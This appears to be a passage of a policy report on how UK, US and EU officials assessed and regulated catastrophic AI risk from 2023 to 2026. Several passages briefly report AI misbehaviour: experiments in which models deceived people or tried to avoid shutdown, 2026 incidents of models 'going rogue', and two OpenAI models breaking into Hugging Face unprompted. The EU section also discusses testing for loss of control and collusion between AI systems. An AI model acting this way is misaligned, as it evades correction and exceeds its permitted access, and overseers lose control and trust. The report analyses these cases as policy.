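The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a much firmer conclusion by choosing to consider a shorter period, the next three years. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), followed an inquiry that took written and oral evidence from witnesses including Google DeepMind and the Government Office for Science. The committee thought a catastrophe causing thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It thought existential risks would almost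 certainly not materialise in that time and very probably not within ten years.

According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee told the government that its approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, but also asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against too much caution over "far-off and improbable risks", as quoted in Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI*.

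"Far-off" and "improbable" are different things, and a short horizon makes them easy to confuse. Consider three invented experts. Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% every year. Ben thinks there is no chance for ten years and then a 2% chance every year. Cat says 1% every year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives:

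| Expert | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ben | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Cat | 3% | 10% | 26% |

If a committee asks about the next three years, Ann and Ben more or less agree and Cat is the outlier. If it asks about the next 30, Ann is the outlier and Ben is the most worried, though none of them has changed their mind. The difference in time frame also means that the Lords and the Government Office for Science could both be right, even though the Lords were nearly certain about the next three years and the Office could not rule out an existential threat at all.

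A short horizon is reasonable if a government can wait until a danger is close and then deal with it quickly, but the committee's own experience isn't encouraging. It published its findings in February 2024, and the government replied on 2 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The House of Lords debated them on 21 November, when more than a quarter of the three-year horizon had passed. In that debate, Lord Strasburger said he was deeply worried about risks "from minor through to catastrophic" and the lack of any meaningful attempt at regulation outside the EU, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

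In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* at RAND, an American research organisation. It reviews what is known about six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes (RAND, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2024).

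AI fits awkwardly into that list. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and telescope surveys, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Van Abel and colleagues dealt with this partly by treating AI as something that could worsen other disasters, including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of governments, economies and infrastructure. They also considered the disempowerment of humanity. This approach is useful because people who find rogue AI far-fetched can still accept that AI might help someone make a pathogen. But it works least well for disempowerment, where experts disagree most.

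The researchers also assessed how each hazard's risk would change over the next decade, rather than over the full 30 years. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. They recommended more federal research to reduce the uncertainty, and plans that allow for what research cannot resolve. A government can follow that advice without agreeing on a probability, but it would still need a rough estimate to divide a budget between AI and supervolcanoes.

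### How a risk register scores risks

Many governments keep a national risk register, a list of the most serious emergencies the country might face. For each risk in the British register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the register, explains that these scenarios are not predictions.

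Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, and plot the scores on a grid. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the edition in force when the British documents appeared, the likelihood bands ran from below 0.2% to above 25%, over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for deliberate attacks. More than a thousand deaths were enough for the top impact score. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the example of a future pandemic in which up to half the population develops symptoms. It rates the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 4, meaning 5–25%.

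Scoring the worst plausible case is a good way to compare pandemics with floods, because both have happened many times. With AI, the choice of scenario largely settles the argument before scoring starts. A sceptic will say that human extinction is a highly unlikely variation that officials should discard, and might suggest a faulty AI agent that shuts down a payment network for a week. A worried expert will reply that extinction is the worst plausible case. If officials use the sceptic's scenario, they can produce a score that both experts accept, but only for the risk of a payments failure.

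Adding extinction to the grid would not help much either. The impact scale stops at 5, so an event that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everybody. The assessment periods are also too short to include the danger Ben foresees, which he doesn't expect to begin for ten years.

Britain has avoided some of these problems by treating AI separately. The 2025 edition of its register calls AI a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than an acute emergency of the kind officials score. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) gives the details and covers 26 such risks, including climate change and biodiversity loss. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, explained the position in February 2026, five months before the latest register came out, and added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does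 include loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

"Chronic" aptly describes some AI risks, such as a growing dependence on systems that nobody fully understands, but it is a poor description of a sudden loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack, which would be emergencies. Classifying all AI risk as chronic lets the government acknowledge it without publishing a likelihood that half the experts would reject.

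### What later events have overtaken

The judgments about what AI could do have become the most outdated. In October 2023, the UK government wrote that AI agents often got stuck in loops and struggled with most tasks. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update published in June 2026, cites estimates that by February 2026 the leading models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 systems, describes an "extraordinary pace of development".

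The office has accordingly dropped "AI Disappoints". In the scenario that replaced it, progress slows after 2028, but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. Even the least capable AI that the office now plans for is well beyond what many experts in 2023 expected by 2030. The forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI were wrong too, since 2025 passed without agreement that it had arrived.

Most experts consulted in 2023 doubted that open-source models would catch up with the leading companies' models. By the 2026 update, open-source models still trailed, but only by about three months. This small gap matters for any policy that relies on a few companies to keep dangerous capabilities under control.

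The word "hypothetical" also describes loss of control less well than it did. No such catastrophe has happened, but the Government Office for Science could cite experiments in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being shut down. It now lists AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. Its key findings include the possibility of "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It still gives no likelihoods. It argues that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that more research was the answer.

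The evidence on biological weapons has changed less than the 2026 update suggests. In 2023 the government said it was unclear whether AI gave would-be attackers anything that a web search did not, because studies had not yet compared the two. The update states that AI systems had since been "found" to increase the risk of severe misuse substantially, but in the May 2025 announcement it cites, Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule this out for its newest model.

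The Lords' forecast has been more accurate so far. It covers the three years to February 2027, and by early December 2026 AI had not caused a disaster on the scale they described. This supports Ann's view, but it supports Ben's equally, because Ben expected nothing to happen yet.

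## How official accounts of AI risk changed with governments, 2023–2026

Official language about AI risk changed a lot between 2023 and 2026, most abruptly in the United States. Experts revised their assessments over the same years, but voters also replaced governments, and the elections may have affected official language more than the evidence did. If so, official statements about catastrophic risk may reflect who is in office more than the risk itself.

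### Elections and evidence side by side

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel. Biden wrote in it that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order required developers of large models that could seriously threaten security or public health to report their safety tests to the government. Such models might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden set a temporary compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which models counted. The rule let the government gather information but didn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

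Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government, they agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or problems of control. Neither Biden nor the governments at Bletchley gave a probability or discussed how much experts disagreed.

The table sets the political events of the next two years beside some of the main evidence from the same months.

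| Period | Political events | Evidence on risk |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Biden's order; Bletchley Declaration | British officials call loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed" |
| May–July 2024 | Labour defeats the Conservatives in Britain | The interim International AI Safety Report finds no significant risk of losing control of existing systems |
| December 2024–February 2025 | Donald Trump revokes and replaces Biden's order; the United States and Britain refuse to sign the Paris declaration; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | OpenAI's o3 achieves a test result that many experts had thought out of reach; the first full safety report finds experts divided over how to interpret the evidence |
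| May–July 2025 | The United States renames its institute and publishes its AI Action Plan | Anthropic can no longer rule out that its newest model would help novices make biological weapons |

The American government expressed less concern about AI risk over these two years, even though the evidence became somewhat more worrying. This shift is hard to explain as a response to the evidence alone.

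Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a replacement three days later. *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "risk" does not appear in the text, and "safe" appears only where the text cites the title of Biden's order. Trump objected to "barriers" to innovation and to AI systems with "engineered social agendas", but did not argue that Biden had overestimated any danger.

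The timing also makes new evidence a less likely cause. Trump promised the repeal during his campaign, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out. That was before OpenAI announced o3's results, and the repeal itself came nine days before the first full International AI Safety Report was published.

Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller justification that February at the AI summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and complained that such conferences tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" (The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). This was mainly a dispute about how much risk to accept, since people can be too risk-averse even when they have the probabilities right. Elections are a reasonable way to settle such disputes, and a new government that tolerates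 more risk than the last one isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence. But voters need to know what the risk is to make that choice well, and Trump's replacement order didn't discuss it.

By July 2025, competition had become the main theme. The White House declared in its AI Action Plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews the plan's 103 recommendations.

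### Britain and France fit less well

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but for almost opposite reasons. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that Britain was following Trump.

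The 60 countries that signed the declaration wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. The text had no warning of catastrophic harm comparable to Bletchley's, so a government could have refused to sign because it was more worried about catastrophe than the signatories were. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, questioned Britain's explanation for not signing, saying it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

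Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, attribute the refusal to Labour's search for economic growth. Labour had planned to regulate AI, but once in office it delayed its bill indefinitely. In January 2025, before Vance's speech, it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that called light regulation a "source of strength". Critch and Luke point out that British policy had also shifted under the Conservatives. Theresa May's government treated AI mainly as a source of growth in 2017, but Boris Johnson's and Rishi Sunak's paid increasing attention to risk, culminating in the Bletchley summit.

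The 2024 election is a poor explanation for how Britain's official account of AI risk changed, because the Conservatives and Labour each changed their emphasis while in government. Neither party needed new evidence about catastrophic risk to do so. Weak growth forecasts and the fear that AI companies would invest elsewhere seem to have mattered more to Labour.

France is a weaker counterexample. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under Emmanuel Macron, who later co-hosted the Paris summit. There he promoted an optimistic vision built around innovation and investment, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). But his priorities may have been much the same in 2023, when France was a guest and could not choose the summit's theme. He also defended regulation against Vance in Paris.

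### Other explanations for 2025

The rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, cannot explain why Trump revoked Biden's order, though it may have influenced what came next. DeepSeek released its cheap and capable model R1 on the day of the revocation in January 2025, and the stock market fell a week later as American investors took alarm. In Paris, Vance warned that adopting cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. Competition was already a concern under Biden, who had also wanted the United States to lead in AI but had presented safety as part of leadership.

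Lobbying is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the change. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. Biden was president throughout, so at least one leading company had changed its position before the administration changed.

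The institute also criticizes the earlier period, arguing that fears about existential risk dominated policy in 2023 and distracted attention from the harm companies were already doing. This is a useful warning against treating the language of 2023 as a neutral baseline from which Trump departed. When governments agreed at Bletchley that AI might do catastrophic harm, British officials considered loss of control hypothetical. The governments were acting on a possibility, and evidence did not force them to adopt that language or force Trump to drop it.

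The remaining possibility, that officials reassessed the danger and found it smaller than they had thought, seems unlikely because both countries continued to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

### Why the testing survived

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June its American counterpart, founded under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center kept testing models, including DeepSeek's, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It also kept its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later renegotiated.

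A study of state legislatures suggests why testing survived when much else did not. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Policy & Internet, 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why early AI laws in American states attracted votes from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators around the end of 2021 and studied the debates over four laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can cause partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

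Legislators could agree about general risks that everyone shared, but they tended to split along party lines over discrimination. They also agreed more easily on light measures such as disclosure, sometimes for incompatible reasons. A Republican might accept a disclosure law because it imposed little burden, while a Democrat might see it as a first step towards stricter rules. Jacobson and colleagues call such agreement "pseudo-consensus".

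Biden's executive order covered fraud, discrimination and workers' rights as well as biological weapons and loss of control. When Trump attacked that approach, he complained about ideological bias, but he never argued that the government should stop testing whether models could help build weapons. Concern about catastrophe may have lost its official prominence partly because Biden had combined it with causes that Republicans already opposed.

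This is only an analogy, though. Jacobson and colleagues' data end in 2022, about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and none of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk. The researchers cite Vance's speech and the renaming of the American institute only as signs that AI policy was becoming more partisan.

### 2026: a new direction under the same president

Trump's opposition to regulation hardened at first. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register (2025). He argued that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race, and that 50 sets of state rules would slow them down. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the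 most onerous laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had passed them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. They were to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but he did not mention laws on catastrophic risk.

In February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reminded a summit in New Delhi that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

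In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. On 21 May, Trump called off signing an order on vetting advanced models because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version of it on 2 June without a ceremony.

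Under the June order, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, had to design classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and set the level at which a model qualifies for review. The NSA's director makes the final decision. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this task could have gone to a civilian standards body. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, called the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

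That month the government went further with Anthropic, imposing export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took the models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Despite its talk of opportunity, the Trump administration had intervened more forcefully than Biden, who had asked developers for their test results.

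More talks followed in August, after incidents in which advanced models had apparently gone rogue (SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026)). On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)).

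The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to monitor models' "alignment" and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

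| Date | The problem, as the White House described it | What it asked of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, along with fraud, discrimination and other harms | Mandatory reports on safety tests |
| January 2025 | Barriers to innovation, and ideological bias | Nothing |
| December 2025 | State laws that slow companies down | Nothing new |
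| June 2026 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary access before release |
| September–December 2026 | Models that behave in unexpected ways | Voluntary controls, audits and board reviews |

By the end of 2026, the White House was again worried about cyberattacks and about AI systems that escape control, two of the three dangers Biden had singled out. But apart from the export controls, it still preferred voluntary measures. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

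The Accord is also more consistent with the campaign against state laws than it seems. In December 2025 Trump had called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider federal reporting rules that would override state ones. A voluntary agreement with the leading companies burdens them about as little as a national standard can.

### What moved the White House

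The sequence of events points to Mythos as the cause of the turn in 2026, which a change of government cannot explain. The Center for American Progress and O'Brien both trace the June order to Anthropic's announcement. Warnings about future models had not prompted such a response from the administration, but Mythos could already find the flaws. According to Koçak and colleagues, even LeCun and Yampolskiy, who disagree about the risk of extinction, agree about the current state of the technology. An official can worry about a model that could help someone break into a bank today without deciding which of them is right about extinction. Hacking was also a familiar threat, for which the government already had agencies, classified tests and export controls.

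The White House in effect waited for evidence of danger before acting, then acted within weeks once Anthropic had demonstrated one. This approach works if the first demonstration does little damage. Mythos was close to the ideal case because Anthropic disclosed what the model could do and initially limited access to a small group of trusted partners. If a less careful developer had built the model, or a thief had stolen it, the first demonstration might have been an attack on the banks.

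Besides the evidence, fear of losing to China influenced the government. It delayed the June order and may have weakened it, since some people in the industry had expected the government to ask for more than 30 days. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes the role of evidence harder to judge. The two sides were already in court over a Pentagon contract when the company announced Mythos, and the models the government took off the market were Anthropic's. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considered the order a step in the right direction, but feared that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

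The companies also had reasons to want a federal arrangement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the June order. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and need institutions capable of evaluating frontier AI. OpenAI may be sincere, but companies facing several different state laws also benefit from a national alternative, especially one they can leave. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the administration for contradictory impulses and for being susceptible to outside interests. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need to redo what it had dismantled in its first year.

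Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the new policy follows the evidence, because the government finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good security reasons to hide the details of a hacking test. But if the threshold is secret, experts cannot say whether it is too high or too low, so their disagreement has no influence on the policy.

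The Accord leaves even more to the companies, which will write the minimum standards for their own controls. They must hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The administration was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In early December 2026 the commitments were still voluntary, and the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers came from American states and the European Union.

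## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, before any American state had regulated frontier developers. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021 as a kind of product safety law, with duties that depended on what an AI system was for. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and it did not fit this design because people could use it for almost anything. Legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that legislators had little choice but to regulate, although there was little consensus about what form the risks would take.

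### A definition without a probability

The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the three-part definition. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of their actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety or rights, to public security or to society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

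The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" let legislators avoid deciding how likely a catastrophe is, which experts dispute. The Act elsewhere defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its duties apply without anyone having to establish a probability. Recital 110 gives examples of the risks, including weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control", as well as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

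Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model counts as having the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and in the later Californian bills. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explains that the most advanced models may pose "novel risks" because they push the state of the art. This reasoning is precautionary because it makes a model's novelty a reason for scrutiny before anyone has found a danger in it.

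A developer can rebut the presumption under *Article 52*. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines require these arguments to concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the classification stands.

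The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and cannot meet it by arguing that AI catastrophes are far-fetched in general. It has to show that something about its own model makes the model harmless, even if the person running the company is a firm sceptic. EU legislators settled the general dispute for legal purposes and left room only for exceptions.

Carey, who estimates the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at about 25, objects that training computation is a poor guide to danger. A smaller model could do serious harm inside critical infrastructure, while a larger one might do none. The Commission accepts part of this objection and can designate smaller models itself. Crossing the threshold also only obliges a developer to investigate and manage the risks, so its crudeness matters less than it would if crossing it led to a ban.

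### Six risks become four

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. In EU product law, technical standards normally turn such general duties into detailed instructions. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by Laura Caroli, explains that standards would have taken too long and that AI safety was too young a field to have settled practices. The Act therefore provides for a voluntary code. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, say that signing it creates a presumption of compliance, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

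The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards while also chairing the International AI Safety Report. About 1,000 people attended the first meeting, in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4% represented companies that provide general-purpose models. But those companies also had separate workshops with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Caroli expected the frankest exchanges to happen in those workshops.

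The first draft of the Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk and, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, left room for others. The final version, from July 2025, lists four that every signatory must assess.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Mandatory |
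| Cyberattacks | Listed | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | An example to consider |

Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to fundamental rights. Rights violations seemed more likely to happen soon, but including them would have made developers' costs harder to predict. Carey notes that an earlier draft had already moved fundamental rights to a group of risks for "potential consideration". Under the final Code, developers must draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy and the environment when they list possible risks, but they may conclude that none of these is systemic.

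The Act's wording made this outcome more likely. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the requirement that a risk be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities, and conclude that a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than older models do. The risk of a model making biological weapons much easier to build passes that test, but discrimination may fail it because older models discriminate too. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake in the Act, since people have used image models far from the frontier to make fake nude pictures. Under this reading, a model could also stop counting as a systemic risk when better ones appear, even if it is as dangerous as before.

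Loss of control stayed on the list from the first draft to the last, although experts still disagreed about how likely it was. The drafters chose a definition that makes this disagreement less important. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without a catastrophe, whereas the International AI Safety Report uses the term for scenarios with no clear way to regain control. A developer can test whether a model deceives people or resists changes to its goals without taking a view on the risk of human extinction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code also covers collusion between AI systems, which matters more as companies set many agents to work together.

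### From a listed risk to a decision to release

The Code's safety and security chapter sets out several steps for a developer to take before putting a model on the market. First, the developer identifies the risks: the four mandatory ones and any others it finds in its own search. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur.

Here the drafters invoke the precautionary principle, which has long guided EU environmental and health policy. They give it an "important role" where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They conclude from it that developers should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks, so a developer can't ignore a danger just because nobody has observed it yet. But the drafters also want the effort to be proportionate to the risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* presents precaution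 and proportionality as joint principles behind the whole Act.

Next, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, which may include forecasts and interviews with experts, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Then it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Experts disagree about this estimate, but the Code makes it easier to give one by accepting words as well as numbers, with "Probability: unlikely" as an example. In the adversarial collaboration on existential risk, the concerned group's 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12% could both count as "unlikely".

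The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each mandatory risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

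The Code lets each company decide where its tiers begin. Suppose two companies have built equally capable models that could help a biology graduate, but not a novice, make a dangerous pathogen. The first company sets its critical tier at help for graduates, so it must add safeguards or hold its model back. The second sets its critical tier at help for novices and releases its model as it is. Both have measurable tiers and a written justification, although the AI Office could object that the second company's justification is inadequate.

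In the first draft, the Code's drafters called for a tier at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", and they asked participants how to define it. Caroli contrasted AI with aviation and energy, where people know how to measure intolerable risk and broadly agree on where it begins. The final Code, published eight months after the first draft, left developers to define the tier.

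Finally, the developer must normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The report gives the model's test results, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer must also forecast when its models will reach the next tier. If a model contributes to a serious incident, a first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Developers need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

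The Code has a shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". A model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without the full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, this treats the level of risk at that time as acceptable by default.

### Who sets the limit

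The EU takes a precautionary approach in which officials decide which risks developers must assess, but it lets developers propose how much risk is acceptable. Critics have attacked both the precaution and the delegation.

Carey thinks the systemic risks of general-purpose AI are too poorly understood to serve as a legal category. Systemic risk in finance is well documented, notably from the 2008 crisis, whereas the risks of general-purpose AI are "speculative, diffuse". In Carey's view, legislators used the term "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty and appeared to act while leaving open whether the risks exist. Carey still wants regulation but doubts that it can be based on this concept.

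The objection has weakened for cyberattacks since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, but it still has some force for a permanent loss of control. The drafters answer it with the precautionary principle. A more practical answer is that much of the missing evidence would have to come from tests of frontier models, so a government that waited for the evidence before requiring the tests might wait a long time.

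The other criticism is that the companies creating the risk have too much say over what counts as acceptable. Carey fears that developers will focus on risks they can measure and neglect the rest, and that a voluntary code could become self-regulation "under the guise of compliance". Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who worry about "risk theatre", in which elaborate procedures give an appearance of control.

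In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs stress that they are independent experts and that their chapter offers one way to meet one subset of the Act's obligations. In the Code, they add that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that developers should be free to use alternatives that work at least as well. That uncertainty is a good reason not to prescribe methods, but a weaker reason to let developers set the limit on acceptable risk. A regulator can let engineers choose how to build a bridge and still specify the load it must carry. But nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Until someone does, the AI Office may do best to compare the signatories' risk tiers, all of which it can see, and ask the most lenient company to explain its choices.

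### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, a small team for checking whether the world's largest technology companies have set their risk tiers correctly (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

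An incident in July had already shown how much the system depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). The Act may cover models that developers never release, so keeping a model in-house does not necessarily exempt it from the AI Office's oversight (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

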